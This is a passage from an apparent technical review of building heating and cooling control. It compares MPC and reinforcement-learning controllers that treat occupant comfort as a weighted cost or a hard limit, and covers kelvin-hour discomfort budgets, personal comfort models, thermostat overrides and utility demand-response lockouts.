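After training their PPO policy, Ziadi and colleagues tried to prove that it would keep all eight zones between 20 and 26 °C. They estimated how strongly temperatures respond to the weather, the controls and each other, and certified the policy as safe with a margin of 2 °C. But in the simulated year, at least one zone was outside the band 15.4% of the time. Under a certified policy, temperatures should never leave the band once inside it, so at least one of the proof's assumptions evidently failed. A certificate is only as reliable as its assumptions, which here include limits on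 disturbances and constants estimated from recorded data.

### A budget of kelvin-hours

Shi and Jones developed a controller that limits how far rooms leave the band as well as how often. The user, who might be a resident or a building's operating team, chooses a budget *α* in kelvin-hours per 15-minute step. The controller is a form of MPC that keeps a running balance *b*. If *v* is the number of kelvin-hours in the latest step, the update is

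*b* ← *b* + *K* × (*α* − *v*)

where *K* was 0.25 in all their tests. Steps with less discomfort than the budget add to the balance, and steps with more reduce it. The controller then plans for a band from *L* − *δ* to *U* + *δ*, where

*δ* = *b* / 0.25 − *ε*

The 0.25 is the length of a step in hours, and *ε* is a safety margin for prediction errors. A positive *δ* widens the band and a negative one narrows it, but *δ* can't fall below −*ε* or exceed a cap, which was 1 K in the simulations and 0.5 K in the field tests.

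With these settings, each unused kelvin-hour widens the band by one kelvin on each side, up to the cap. A budget of 0.005 Kh per step comes to 0.48 Kh a day, so an hour at one degree outside the original band uses about two days' budget. The formula doesn't limit how much unused budget can build up, so a mild month without discomfort would leave about 14 Kh, enough for 14 hours at one degree below the original band in the next cold spell.

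Their one-zone simulation used the Brussels house during the two weeks around its day of highest heating demand. With a discomfort budget of 0.005 Kh per step, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the default controller and produced 36.2% fewer kelvin-hours of discomfort. The default controller kept the house at 20.5 °C while it was empty, although the comfort band allowed 16 °C, so a simple timetable could probably have achieved some of the saving. A budget ten times as large increased the saving only to 35.7%, so in this house, at least, the tighter limit reduced the saving only slightly.

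The controller also kept average discomfort within 2% of its budget with four different kinds of building model. An MPC with a slack penalty could reach a similar total discomfort with slightly less energy, but only after the researchers had found the right penalty weight, and with a burst of discomfort early in the run.

The second simulation gave each of two rooms in a Milan flat its own discomfort budget, although they shared a heat pump. Energy use fell by 18.9–20.5%, and discomfort in individual rooms, measured in kelvin-hours (Kh), fell by 9.4–64.3%. The default controller was easy to beat, since it left more than 5 Kh a day in each room. Still, the learned controller kept each room close to its own budget, even when one budget was two and a half times the other. The crowded Zone 6 in the Moroccan houses had no such protection, because its discomfort counted only as part of a total.

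Shi and Jones ran their field tests in an occupied house in Switzerland with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They set the lower edge of the band at 21.5 °C and, after feedback from the residents, lowered it to as little as 19.5 °C in strong sun. They counted only discomfort from cold. The table converts their results to daily figures.

| Six-day test, 2026 | Budget (Kh a day) | Result (Kh a day) | Average indoor temperature | Average outdoor temperature |
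|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller, February | none | 0.19 | 22.1 °C | 8.1 °C |
| Budget controller, March | 1.44 | 1.39 | 21.7 °C | 6.3 °C |
| Budget controller, April | 4.80 | 2.73 | 21.7 °C | 12.6 °C |
| Budget controller, May | 2.88 | 2.67 | 21.6 °C | 9.7 °C |

All three tests ended within budget, including the one in May, when someone opened a window and the temperature dropped. The April test provides little evidence about the controller, because the weather was so mild that the house didn't get cold enough to use up the budget even with the heating almost off for the last three days.

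Residents had much less discomfort under the existing controller than under any of the budgets. A budget sets a maximum amount of discomfort, and a controller that minimises energy will use most of it if the weather allows. Users who don't know how comfortable their home already is could therefore choose a budget that makes it less comfortable. The weather differed too much between the tests to compare energy use fairly, so the field evidence supports the claim that the budgeted controller can keep to a budget, but not that it saves energy.

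### Two ways to spend half a kelvin-hour

A daily budget of 0.48 Kh allows a room to be 0.24 K too cold for two hours, which few people would notice, or 2 K too cold for about a quarter of an hour, which many would.

The PPD formula gives a rough comparison. If, as before, 22.5 °C is neutral and each degree moves the predicted vote by a third of a point, about 10% of people are dissatisfied at 21 °C, 12% at 20.76 °C and 34% at 19 °C. Multiplied by the time spent at each temperature, the extra dissatisfaction compared with 21 °C is about 50% greater for the short, cold spell than for the longer, milder one. But the formula assumes steady conditions, and someone who has been warm all morning may hardly cool down in fifteen minutes. People who are old or ill might judge both cases differently.

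CIBSE's *TM52 The Limits of Thermal Comfort*, the overheating guidance British engineers use, sets three criteria rather than a single total. As IES's *Adaptive Comfort Criteria* summarises them, a room may exceed its temperature threshold by 1 K or more for at most 3% of occupied hours from May to September. A daily score that combines the size and duration of the excess may not be above 6. The excess may never be more than 4 K. A room that fails any two of these criteria counts as overheating. The guidance rounds each excess to the nearest degree, so an excess of 0.24 K would count as zero.

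The cap on *δ*, which has a similar purpose to the 4 K rule, stops a large credit from widening the band by more than 1 K. A kelvin-hour budget would be easier to defend to occupants with a separate limit on how far the temperature can go outside the band.

### When no plan can keep the limit

Some limits are impossible to keep. A heating system designed for −5 °C outside may not hold 21 °C indoors at −15 °C, and a house without cooling can't stay below 24 °C in a heatwave. In the Brussels house, even the MPC with the strict limit and perfect forecasts still had 4.3 Kh of discomfort over two weeks. When the limit can't be kept, a controller with only a strict limit can't produce a plan, as happened in the January office.

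When no plan can meet the comfort limit, the controller usually finds the plans with the least violation, then picks the one among them that uses the least energy. Many limits seem impossible to meet only because the system started too late, which is why the GSA lease requires landlords to start their systems before the first working hour. Violations can also alert the owner to equipment problems. If a room misses its limit every January because the heat pump is too small, the owner has a reason to replace the pump, whereas a weighted sum would only show a slightly worse score.

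A comfort limit is mathematically equivalent to a weighted sum with a very large weight on discomfort. In practice, though, any weight above the shadow price gives the same result, so nobody has to agree on an exact figure. People still have to agree on the comfort band, and its edge matters a great deal, because a controller that minimises energy will keep a heated room close to the lowest temperature allowed.

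The second rule also doesn't specify how to divide heat between rooms when several are too cold. Suppose a heat pump can't warm two rooms fully. Minimising total kelvin-hours sends the heat to the room that warms up most easily and leaves the draughty one cold. Minimising discomfort in the colder room sends the heat to the draughty one instead. A limit of 21 °C for both rooms doesn't determine which of these to minimise, so on the coldest days its supporters also have to decide how much one person's discomfort counts against another's.

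## The case for letting occupants define comfort

Someone in the January office may be cold at 21.5 °C, even though that temperature is inside the comfort band. The American standard ASHRAE 55 defines thermal comfort as a condition of mind in which a person is satisfied with the thermal environment. If that is right, occupants are the authority on their own comfort, and a designer who picks a band or a weight before anyone has moved in is guessing how they will feel. PMV is also a guess, and it predicts an individual's sensation correctly only about a third of the time, according to figures cited in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026). A formula may be a sensible starting point, but on this view occupants' reports of how they feel should override it once they are available.

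Occupants' judgements can replace the formula for *c*, the discomfort in each step, and can also determine *w*, the amount of energy worth spending to avoid it. In most research, occupants define *c* but the designer still chooses *w*.

### Votes and personal comfort models

The simplest way to let occupants define comfort is to ask them how they feel. *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2021) models a 9 m² private office whose occupant can feel cold, comfortable or hot, with probabilities that depend on the air temperature. The objective adds a penalty of 100 whenever the occupant feels cold or hot. At a temperature where this happens 20% of the time, the expected penalty is 20, so the learner gets a graded signal even though each vote adds either 0 or 100.

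A personal comfort model fits such probabilities to one person's votes. Hirsch and colleagues gave 72 office workers a smartwatch that asked seven times a day, for four weeks, whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or neither. Sensors at work and at home recorded temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, and a ring recorded heart rate. For each person, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the answer from the readings. A controller could then use

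*c* = 1 − P("no change")

in place of degrees outside the band. The same 21 °C would count as discomfort for someone likely to ask for more heat and as almost none for a colleague who is content.

The typical personal model was right 78% of the time, only slightly better than always predicting the most common answer, which was right 75% of the time. On a score that weights the three answers equally, the personal models reached 0.41, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Cohort models, which pool votes from similar people so that newcomers don't have to vote, scored below 0.33.

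A model of one person's comfort can be accurate overall and still miss the rare requests for a change, which are the only votes a controller would act on. In an older dataset from Singapore, one person answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. The model for that person was 97% accurate but missed all six requests for a warmer or cooler room.

Researchers often cite 60 to 200 votes per person as enough to model that person's comfort. Hirsch and colleagues doubt this, since their models showed no steady improvement even for the people who had voted most. Under one rule of thumb, a model needs ten examples of the rarest answer for each input. Their models had six inputs and so needed 60 examples per person, but participants gave an average of 6.8. At that rate, a person would have to answer seven prompts a day for about 35 weeks to reach 60. The shortage is worse in well-run buildings, where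 occupants seldom want a change. Hirsch and colleagues recommend controlled thermal conditions in future studies, which in practice means deliberately making some people uncomfortable.

### Signals from the body

Wearable sensors might spare people some of this voting once a model has learned what their discomfort looks like. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used existing records from 14 people: heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, the temperature close to the body, the weather and comfort votes. They trained a model for each person and put its prediction into an RL reward:

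*w*₁ × *p* − *w*₂ × |*a*| − *w*₃ × *s* − *w*₄ × *E*

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the person wants no further change, and *a* is the change in temperature, up to five steps either way. The switching term *s* is 1 if the action differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise, and *E* is a proxy for energy use. The researchers chose all four weights, and they tried "Comfort", "Balanced" and "Energy" versions of one controller. They therefore decided how much *p* counted, even though *p* itself depended on the occupants' bodies.

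The models' accuracy ranged from 39% to 93% between participants. The model with 93% accuracy did no better than chance after adjusting for how often that participant gave each answer. The records contained no indoor temperatures or HVAC data, so the researchers scored each controller with the same model that guided it. If a model predicts "no change" nearly all the time, its controller will score well whatever it does.

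### Comparisons and past behaviour

People tend to be more consistent when they compare two experiences than when they rate one. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, therefore ask the occupant a single question each evening: was today better than yesterday? If *J* is the occupant's hidden satisfaction with a day, the model assumes that

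P(prefers today) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*J*today − *J*yesterday)))

so a difference of one unit gives a 73% chance of preferring the better day, and three units give 95%. The algorithm keeps every satisfaction function that fits the answers about as well as the best one does. For the next day, it picks the settings that could bring the largest improvement under any of them, given the outdoor temperature. The settings are the lower edge of an MPC's daytime band and an energy price above which that edge drops to 20 °C.

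If occupants can see the heating bill, their comparisons of whole days could show how much they would pay for comfort as well as what they find uncomfortable. Wang and colleagues' two simulated occupants did not test this, because one cared only about cost and the other only about comfort. Over two months, the first saved up to 18.6% compared with the building's standard controller, and the second had up to 23% less discomfort. The second occupant's preference is also unusual. One term in its discomfort formula, 100 × (*T* − (*T*outdoor + 20))², is lowest at 15 °C indoors when it is −5 °C outside. The indoor temperature that minimises this term rises by 1 °C per degree outdoors, whereas the neutral temperature in the ASHRAE adaptive model rises by only 0.31 °C. The result shows that the algorithm can learn a preference from daily answers, even one that few people have.

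Simple votes can also let occupants define comfort. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) treats "prefer warmer" as evidence that the person's satisfaction is still rising with temperature at that point, and "satisfied" as evidence that it has levelled off. It assumes that each person has one best temperature, which greatly reduces the number of votes needed to find it.

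Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from people's behaviour, without asking them what they prefer. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, did something close to this in an occupied house in Indiana. They used a month of heating records to adjust the weights in their learner's objective until its plans resembled what the existing system had done. The resulting weight on temperature was about zero. The setpoint had been mostly constant that month, so the records contained little evidence of what the residents would have given up to keep it.

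The house became cold at the start of the trial, and the learner quickly raised the weight. From then on it followed a second reward, in which the researchers had set the price of discomfort by hand at $3 per kelvin-hour, the cost of 20 kWh at the local tariff. The residents' past behaviour had therefore supplied only a poor starting point.

The occupants reported discomfort three times in 30 days, twice when the house was at 18 °C, the setpoint they had requested for those hours. People, like designers, can misjudge in advance what they will find comfortable, which is a good reason to keep asking occupants.

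### Overrides as a penalty

When someone turns the heating up, the thermostat records the time, the room temperature and the new setpoint without any survey. *CityLearn v2* fits a curve to such records:

P(override) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × *T*)))

It has separate values of *a* and *b* for different types of occupant and for raising and lowering the setpoint. A designer can then simulate overrides and add a fixed penalty to the objective for each one.

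If *a* = 36 and *b* = −2, for example, the chance that someone turns the heating up is 2% at 20 °C, 12% at 19 °C, 50% at 18 °C and 98% at 16 °C. A fixed penalty per override therefore works like a soft limit around 19 °C. The expected penalty levels off in a very cold room, as the Gaussian penalty does, because the person is already almost certain to turn the heating up.

An override may have little to do with temperature, though. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, sent short surveys to adults in 20 American homes, some at random times and some straight after a thermostat change. The surveys also covered clothes, windows, fans and other things that affect warmth. Of the 220 replies that gave a reason for acting, 54% described feeling too hot or cold, but 47% gave a reason that was at least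 partly something else. Nineteen replies involved another person, and only one mentioned money. A controller that treats every override as a complaint about temperature would be wrong about many of them.

### Three people and one thermostat

Knowing exactly what each person wants does not settle what temperature a shared room should be. Suppose three people in one zone prefer 20, 22 and 25 °C, and each person's discomfort rises by the same amount for every degree above or below their preference.

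| Rule | Setpoint | Average deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the average deviation | 22 °C | 1.67 °C | 3 °C |
| Minimise the largest deviation | 22.5 °C | 1.83 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Majority vote between any two setpoints | 22 °C | 1.67 °C | 3 °C |
| Put the most people within 1 °C of their preference | 21 °C | 2.00 °C | 4 °C |

If three occupants prefer 20, 22 and 25 °C, the average deviation from their preferences is smallest at the median, 22 °C, because any move away from it takes the room further from two people's preferences and closer to one's. Majority rule also selects 22 °C. The people who prefer 22 and 25 °C would choose it over any colder setpoint, and the people who prefer 20 and 22 °C would choose it over any warmer one. This assumes that everyone has a single best temperature. If each person voted only for their favourite, the result would be a three-way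 tie.

Minimising the largest deviation puts the setpoint halfway between the lowest and highest stated preferences. This suits the person who prefers 25 °C better than majority rule does, but it also rewards exaggeration. If that person claims to want 28 °C, the setpoint rises to 24 °C, only a degree below their true preference. Under majority rule, nobody can gain by exaggerating, but the person who prefers 25 °C is outvoted every day.

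A controller follows the last rule in the table if it maximises the number of satisfied votes and people accept one degree either side of their preferred temperature. This rule satisfies two people and leaves the third 4 °C too cold. In winter it also uses the least energy of the four, so a controller that saves energy subject to "most occupants satisfied" would choose it. All four rules rely entirely on what occupants want, but someone still has to choose between them. A desk heater for the third person, or a seat in a warmer zone, may help more than any of the rules.

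### Overrides as a right

If occupants define comfort, the controller should treat an override as a decision as well as data, and obey it even when that disrupts the controller's plan. The largest test of this principle is demand response, in which electricity companies pay households to let someone adjust their thermostats remotely when demand is high. These programmes mostly use simple rules, but a learned controller in a home raises the same question of who makes the final decision.

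Up to 30% of households override the setpoint during demand-response events, according to a 2017 industry report that Pathak and colleagues cite. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) cites earlier research in which smart thermostats alone saved no energy, partly because people overrode their algorithms. For a utility, these overrides are lost savings, but they can equally be seen as households declining to give up comfort to save energy. Ecobee thermostats let people set some of their limits in advance. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) describes a slider that sets how many degrees Fahrenheit a programme may shift the temperature.

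In Texas in June 2021, people had the right to override remote changes to their thermostats, but some did not know that they had enrolled in a programme that allowed those changes. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) reports that Karen Rogers's family in Galveston found their home uncomfortably hot and learned from an activity log that the utility had started a "saving event". The programme, Smart Savers Texas, offered people entry into a sweepstake for enrolling. EnergyHub, which ran it, told the station that events raised the temperature by up to four degrees, that every participant had agreed to the terms and that anyone could opt out at any time. CenterPoint Energy, the local utility, said that it had held a test event from 2 to 5 p.m. on 16 June. PolitiFact describes a Houston family who "woke up sweating" with their thermostat, which had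 come with a home security package, at 78 °F (26 °C).

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Xcel Energy locked 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for hours on a day in late August 2022 when temperatures reached the 90s Fahrenheit. The customers knew that something was happening but could not stop it. They had joined a programme that paid $100 at enrolment and $25 a year. One man found the thermostat in his partner's home fixed at 78 or 79 °F, and some customers reported 88 °F (31 °C) indoors. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage combined with hot weather, and said this was the first such lockout in the programme's six years. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, pointed out that the programme was voluntary.

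The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) reports that customers could normally override the company's control of their thermostats, but not in an "energy emergency". The marketing is worded less carefully. An undated Google page for Xcel customers in Colorado and Minnesota says "you will always remain in control", and a Greater Grid enrolment page for the Xcel programme says customers can "opt out of any event, any time".

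Romine's defence has some force, since a short period of heat in many homes may prevent a blackout that would leave everyone without cooling. But the person in the room may not have agreed to the terms. Google's agreement for a similar programme in British Columbia requires the participant to hold the utility account, so a partner, child or lodger has no say. The agreement lets people override an event, though they can lose their reward by doing so. A household can decide whether the override is worth that loss, whereas a lock removes the decision. Utilities can also ask customers to use less electricity. A brief from the Colorado General Assembly lists emergency alerts that do this, one of which Xcel issued in August 2025 during high temperatures and a power plant outage.

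### Who answers, and what silence means

Occupants can only define comfort through the answers they give. Participants in Hirsch and colleagues' study had to complete 75% of the prompts to keep an Apple Watch as compensation. An ordinary office offers no such reward, so the people who vote there are likely to be the ones who want something changed. Suppose 20 of 100 people are dissatisfied, and half of them vote, along with a tenth of the others. The controller receives ten complaints and eight votes of approval, so 56% of the votes are negative although 80% of the people are content. Prompting people at random times reduces this bias if they answer.

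Software that understands ordinary speech might make it easier to respond. So far, language-model research on comfort has mostly produced advisory tools and analyses of feedback, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026). One system it reviews can turn a conversational request into input for a learned controller, but has no connection to live sensors.

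Silence is even harder to interpret than a biased vote. Someone who never touches the thermostat may be comfortable, away from the desk or unaware that it works, or may have given up after a year of complaining without result. If an office controller treated silence as consent, as Mozer's lighting controller did, it would lower the heating most for the people least willing to complain.

Sensors can fill in for missing votes, but they reduce privacy. An employer could also use heart rate and location records from a workplace to see who is ill, stressed or absent. Hirsch and colleagues stored their sensor data on memory cards instead of sending it wirelessly, partly because the sensors stood in participants' workplaces. They also collected questionnaires on personality and mental health. The intrusive data were the least useful. Room temperature had a correlation of 0.45 with people's preferences,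 compared with 0.02 for heart rate and no more than 0.23 for any personality or symptom score. A cheap thermometer and an occasional question may be better value than a wearable, at least until studies with more discomfort votes show otherwise.

Overrides have a different weakness as training data, because a controller penalised for each override scores better whenever overriding becomes harder. Moving the control from the wall into an app with a password could halve the number of overrides without changing the temperature. In an office on the GSA's standard lease, where the landlord has to lock the thermostats, the penalty would be zero however cold people were. Programme operators have a similar incentive, since *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) notes that a demand response programme may face financial penalties if too many people opt out. Occupants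 can also exploit such a programme by turning up the heating before an event they expect.

A designer who wants to use overrides as a signal must therefore first guarantee occupants the right to make them. The controller should not influence how easy the thermostat is to reach, how quickly it responds or how long an override lasts, and the log should include override attempts that the system refused.

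## What changes when comfort is a limit instead of a price

Whether discomfort is measured from a temperature band or from occupants' votes, the designer must still decide whether to weigh it against energy use or limit it. Most published comparisons of MPC and RL can't show how much this decision matters because they test each method with only one form of the comfort requirement. A difference in energy use could therefore come from the method or from the form. Liebeskind and colleagues varied both in the simulated Brussels house.

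### One house, three algorithms, two forms

The researchers compared MPC with two RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG. In the soft form, each algorithm minimised the weighted sum of energy and discomfort at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. In the hard form, MPC used a weight of 1,000, while versions of SAC and DDPG adjusted their own multipliers to try to bring discomfort to zero. The researchers ran 128 trials to find good training settings for each learner at each weight, then trained five copies from different random starts. The comfort band was centred on 22.5 °C. Its width changed between test periods but was the same for every controller.

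The table gives averages over three two-week test periods outside the summer. For the learners, ± is the standard deviation across the five copies.

| Controller | Form | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (Kh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PI controller | – | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | Soft, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Soft, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 ± 5.9 |
| DDPG | Soft, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 ± 6.6 |
| MPC | Hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
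| SAC | Hard | 2.81 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |
| DDPG | Hard | 2.76 | 12.7 ± 6.0 |
| SAC | Soft, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 ± 0.3 |
| DDPG | Soft, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 ± 0.4 |

At a weight of 2, the three algorithms differ by at most 2% in energy use. Switching to the hard form raises energy use by 7% for MPC, 33% for SAC and 30% for DDPG. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the form and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does.

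That is true of the soft controllers at a weight of 2, but the algorithm matters a lot once the limit is strict. Under the same limit, SAC used 22% more energy than MPC and DDPG used 20% more, and both left the house less comfortable. Even the soft MPC used less energy than both hard learners and kept the house more comfortable. Most of the extra 30% therefore seems to come from how the learners handled the limit, since MPC came closer to meeting it with only 7% more energy. DDPG's extra energy may not have improved comfort at all, because the fall in discomfort from 14.3 to 12.7 Kh is much smaller than the variation between copies.

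One likely reason is that the learners had less information. MPC received a full 24-hour forecast, including the heat given off by people and appliances, and estimated the temperatures of the walls and floor. The learners received forecasts for only a few points up to 12 hours ahead, and had no information about heat from people and appliances or the temperatures of the walls and floor. When discomfort carries a very large penalty, a controller that predicts temperatures poorly can reduce its risk of incurring that penalty by keeping the house warmer than necessary.

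### When the best plan is no heating

At the lowest weights, the best plan was to leave the heating off. This caused 2,390 Kh of discomfort, which means the house averaged 7 K below its comfort band across all hours, day and night.

The objective's own arithmetic shows why. Liebeskind and colleagues divided energy use by a reference of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day, so the total over a test period is

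48 × *E* + *w* × *C*

where *E* is energy in kWh per square metre, *C* is discomfort in kelvin-hours, and 48 is 24 hours divided by 0.5. With the heating off, *E* is zero and the total is 2,390 × *w*. The soft MPC in the table used 2.16 kWh and left 6.5 Kh, so its total is about 104 + 6.5 × *w*. The controller prefers the lower total.

| Weight | Total with no heating | Total with normal heating |
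|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48 | 104 |
| 0.044 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.07 | 168 | 104 |
| 0.11 | 256 | 104 |
| 2 | 4,780 | 117 |

Below a weight of about 0.044, leaving the house cold gives a better score than heating it normally. A little heating can score better than either, because avoiding the first kelvin-hours of discomfort takes very little energy.

At a weight of 0.07, MPC still left the heating off, even though heating would have cut its two-week total by more than a third. It began to heat somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11, while the learners began at lower weights. Liebeskind and colleagues point to MPC's 24-hour plan, which includes all the energy used today but not the comfort that heat stored in the floor provides tomorrow. The weight at which heating starts therefore depends partly on how far ahead the controller plans.

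Energy use and discomfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. For this house, that range means valuing one kelvin-hour at 0.2 to 1.6 kWh of electricity. Above that range, raising the weight still improved comfort for a while with little extra energy. Raising it from 0.375 to 2 cut discomfort under the learned controllers to about a seventh and increased their energy use by only 5–9%. For MPC, the same change cut discomfort by more than half and increased energy use by 3%. Manjavacas and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated buildings, where comfort improved most at the lower weights. If a paper reports a single weight without saying where it falls in this range, readers can learn little about how the controller will behave.

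### Why the hard limit was a very large weight

No controller could always keep the house inside the comfort band, so the weight of 1,000 in MPC led it to the plan with the least discomfort. At that weight, one kelvin-hour of discomfort counted as much as 4,000 kWh of energy use.

The learners also ended up with a large weight, because with a bound of zero their multipliers could only rise, and all of them reached the cap of 100. Each learner was then optimizing an ordinary weighted sum in which one kelvin-hour counted as much as 400 kWh, nearly all the electricity the soft MPC used in two weeks. With a cap of 10 or 1,000, the "hard" learners would probably have used a different amount of energy.

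To check this explanation, Liebeskind and colleagues trained ordinary soft learners at a fixed weight of 100. Their energy use was closer to the hard learners' than to that of soft learners at a weight of 2. They also caused less discomfort than the hard learners, which is odd if the two forms are equivalent. A difference in tuning may explain this. For the hard learners, the researchers chose the training settings with the lowest energy use among those that caused no more discomfort than the PI controller, which is a lenient standard. For the soft learners, they chose settings using the weighted sum itself, so at a weight of 100 every kelvin-hour of discomfort counted heavily.

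### What the last kelvin-hours take

At weights up to 2, avoiding one kelvin-hour of discomfort took at most 6.5 kWh for the whole house. Moving from a weight of 2 to a hard limit took 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 kWh with SAC and 75 kWh with DDPG, although the DDPG figure is very uncertain because discomfort changed so little.

The steep rise probably reflects the timing of the remaining discomfort. Once a controller heats the house sensibly, most remaining discomfort is likely to occur just after the comfort band narrows, when the family comes home or the schedule changes. To remove it, the controller has to start warming a slow-heating floor hours earlier, and some of that heat is lost before anyone benefits.

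With the hard limit, MPC used an extra 27 kWh over two weeks and avoided 2.1 kelvin-hours (Kh) of discomfort, roughly equivalent to one hour at two degrees too cold. Households would disagree about whether that is worth the extra energy.

### Other buildings

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* makes a similar comparison in many more buildings, using the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller has to run commercial buildings it has never run before. The competition's score gives comfort a weight of 0.6, and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.2 each. Like Mozer's formula, the score measures discomfort as lost productivity.

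The study ran MPC with a hard comfort limit and with several comfort weights on 30 training scenarios and 48 new buildings. The table compares each weight with the hard limit.

| Weight (watts per degree, per zone) | Training: energy and carbon | Training: discomfort | New buildings: energy and carbon | New buildings: discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 10,000 | −0.2% | Same | −0.8% | 1.9 times |
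| 3,000 | −3% | 6 times | −22% | 76 times |
| 1,000 | −44% | 860 times | −82% | 1,070 times |

As in Brussels, a large enough comfort weight gives the same result as the limit, while with a low weight the controller stops maintaining comfort. The weight has to be high partly because this MPC plans only one five-minute step ahead, so its objective includes almost none of the later benefit of heating.

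The weight that scored best on the training buildings, 10,000, scored 3.9% worse overall than the hard limit on the new buildings. Most of the gap came from a few cities. The weight scored 11.6% worse than the limit in Phoenix and the same in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore, so a designer who tested only in those three cities would have missed the problem.

The researchers also worked out when weighting comfort is better than setting a limit. On the training buildings, giving up one unit of comfort saved about 0.15 units of weighted energy and carbon but lowered the score by 0.6 for the lost comfort. Meeting the limit therefore helped the score about four times as much as the extra energy and carbon hurt it. If comfort's weight in the score were below 0.15, a soft controller with a suitable weight would score better. Its largest advantage was 28%, when the researchers cut comfort's weight to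 0.006, a hundredth of the original.

The researchers trained PPO with a fixed penalty, an adjustable multiplier or a projection layer that corrected its actions. The fixed penalty was well above the level at which it should, in theory, match the limit, yet the policy never learned to keep rooms comfortable. The researchers suspect that a single reward shared by all zones hid the effect of each room. The projection layer kept discomfort low from the start, but energy use and emissions got worse late in training, for reasons they could not identify. The multiplier eventually gave the best score of the three. So a fixed penalty and a limit can have the same ideal solution, but a learning algorithm may find it with only one of them.

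These results also suggest that the algorithm matters at least as much as the form. On the competition's hidden buildings, where lower scores are better, the hard and soft MPC both scored about 0.012, while the three PPO versions scored between 0.035 and 0.059. The PPO learners used default settings in buildings with many zones, whereas the learners in Brussels controlled only one zone and used settings from an extensive search. Careful tuning may be why the algorithms looked interchangeable in Brussels.

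In *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) found a clearer advantage for treating comfort as a hard limit. They simulated a month of cooling in a 100 m² office in Indiana, with electricity nearly three times as expensive in the afternoon. Their constrained learner restricts each training update so that estimated discomfort stays below a small bound.

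With a penalty factor of 0.1, PPO spent $22.00 and left about 30 Kh of discomfort. With a factor of 1, it spent $27.00 and left 1.4 Kh. The constrained learner did slightly better on both counts, spending $26.00 and leaving 1.1 Kh. A second constrained learner, which used a linear policy instead of a neural network, spent $24.90 and left 0.3 Kh. The fixed-penalty learners all used neural networks, so some of that improvement may have come from the simpler policy.

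The saving was also only in money. The linear learner cooled the office in advance while electricity was cheap, and used 30% more energy than an MPC that minimised energy use. Sanchez and Cai had trouble with a bound of zero too, which made training unstable, but 0.1 worked well.

### Which mistake is worse

One argument for treating comfort as a price is that every working "hard" controller in the Brussels house still used a weight to trade comfort against energy. A designer who calls the requirement a limit avoids stating that weight, and the controller may then use 13 kWh to prevent one kelvin-hour of discomfort that the occupants would have accepted.

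The risk of choosing the wrong comfort weight favors treating comfort as a limit. With MPC, a weight that was far too high raised energy use by 7%, which was still 8% less than the ordinary PI controller used. A weight that was too low left the house unheated. A designer who doesn't know where the sensitive range lies is therefore much safer choosing a weight that is too high. This is less true of the learners, whose hard versions used 11–13% more energy than the PI controller.

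A badly chosen band can also do harm, but that harm is easier to limit and detect. In Shi and Jones's tests on the same house, even a tenfold larger discomfort budget changed energy use only slightly. If a designer sets the band's lower edge a degree too low, the rooms will be about a degree too cold, which is easy to measure. By contrast, a weight set at half its correct value might have little effect or make the controller turn the heating off.

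The exact percentages from Brussels apply to one well-understood house with a heat pump, a mild climate and no cooling. The forecasts were perfect, and the researchers fitted MPC's model to the same simulation that MPC then controlled. The ranking of the algorithms changed even between test periods, with MPC ahead in the two cold periods and SAC ahead in the mildest.

Forecast errors require a wider safety margin, so meeting a strict comfort limit should take more energy. As a rough guide to how much more, Shi and Jones's controller needed about 4% more energy to keep discomfort at the same level when they increased the sensor noise and forecast errors in the Brussels house.

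They also tried three weights on squared deviations in the occupied Swiss house, for two days each. As the weight fell from 50 to 5 and then to 1, discomfort rose from 0.5 to 1.5 and then 5.2 Kh a day, and the heat delivered fell from 105 to 88 and then 67 kWh a day. Both changes are in the direction predicted by the simulations, but the last test also had the mildest and sunniest weather, which accounts for an unknown part of the saving.

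## Whether comfort measures match what occupants feel

The comparisons of weights and limits scored each controller on a computed number, usually kelvin-hours outside a comfort band. If that number doesn't match what occupants feel, a strict limit and a high weight both make the controller use energy to improve the number rather than comfort. Researchers have tested predicted mean vote (PMV), the most widely used comfort index, against tens of thousands of ratings from occupants of real buildings.

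### How Fanger built the predicted vote

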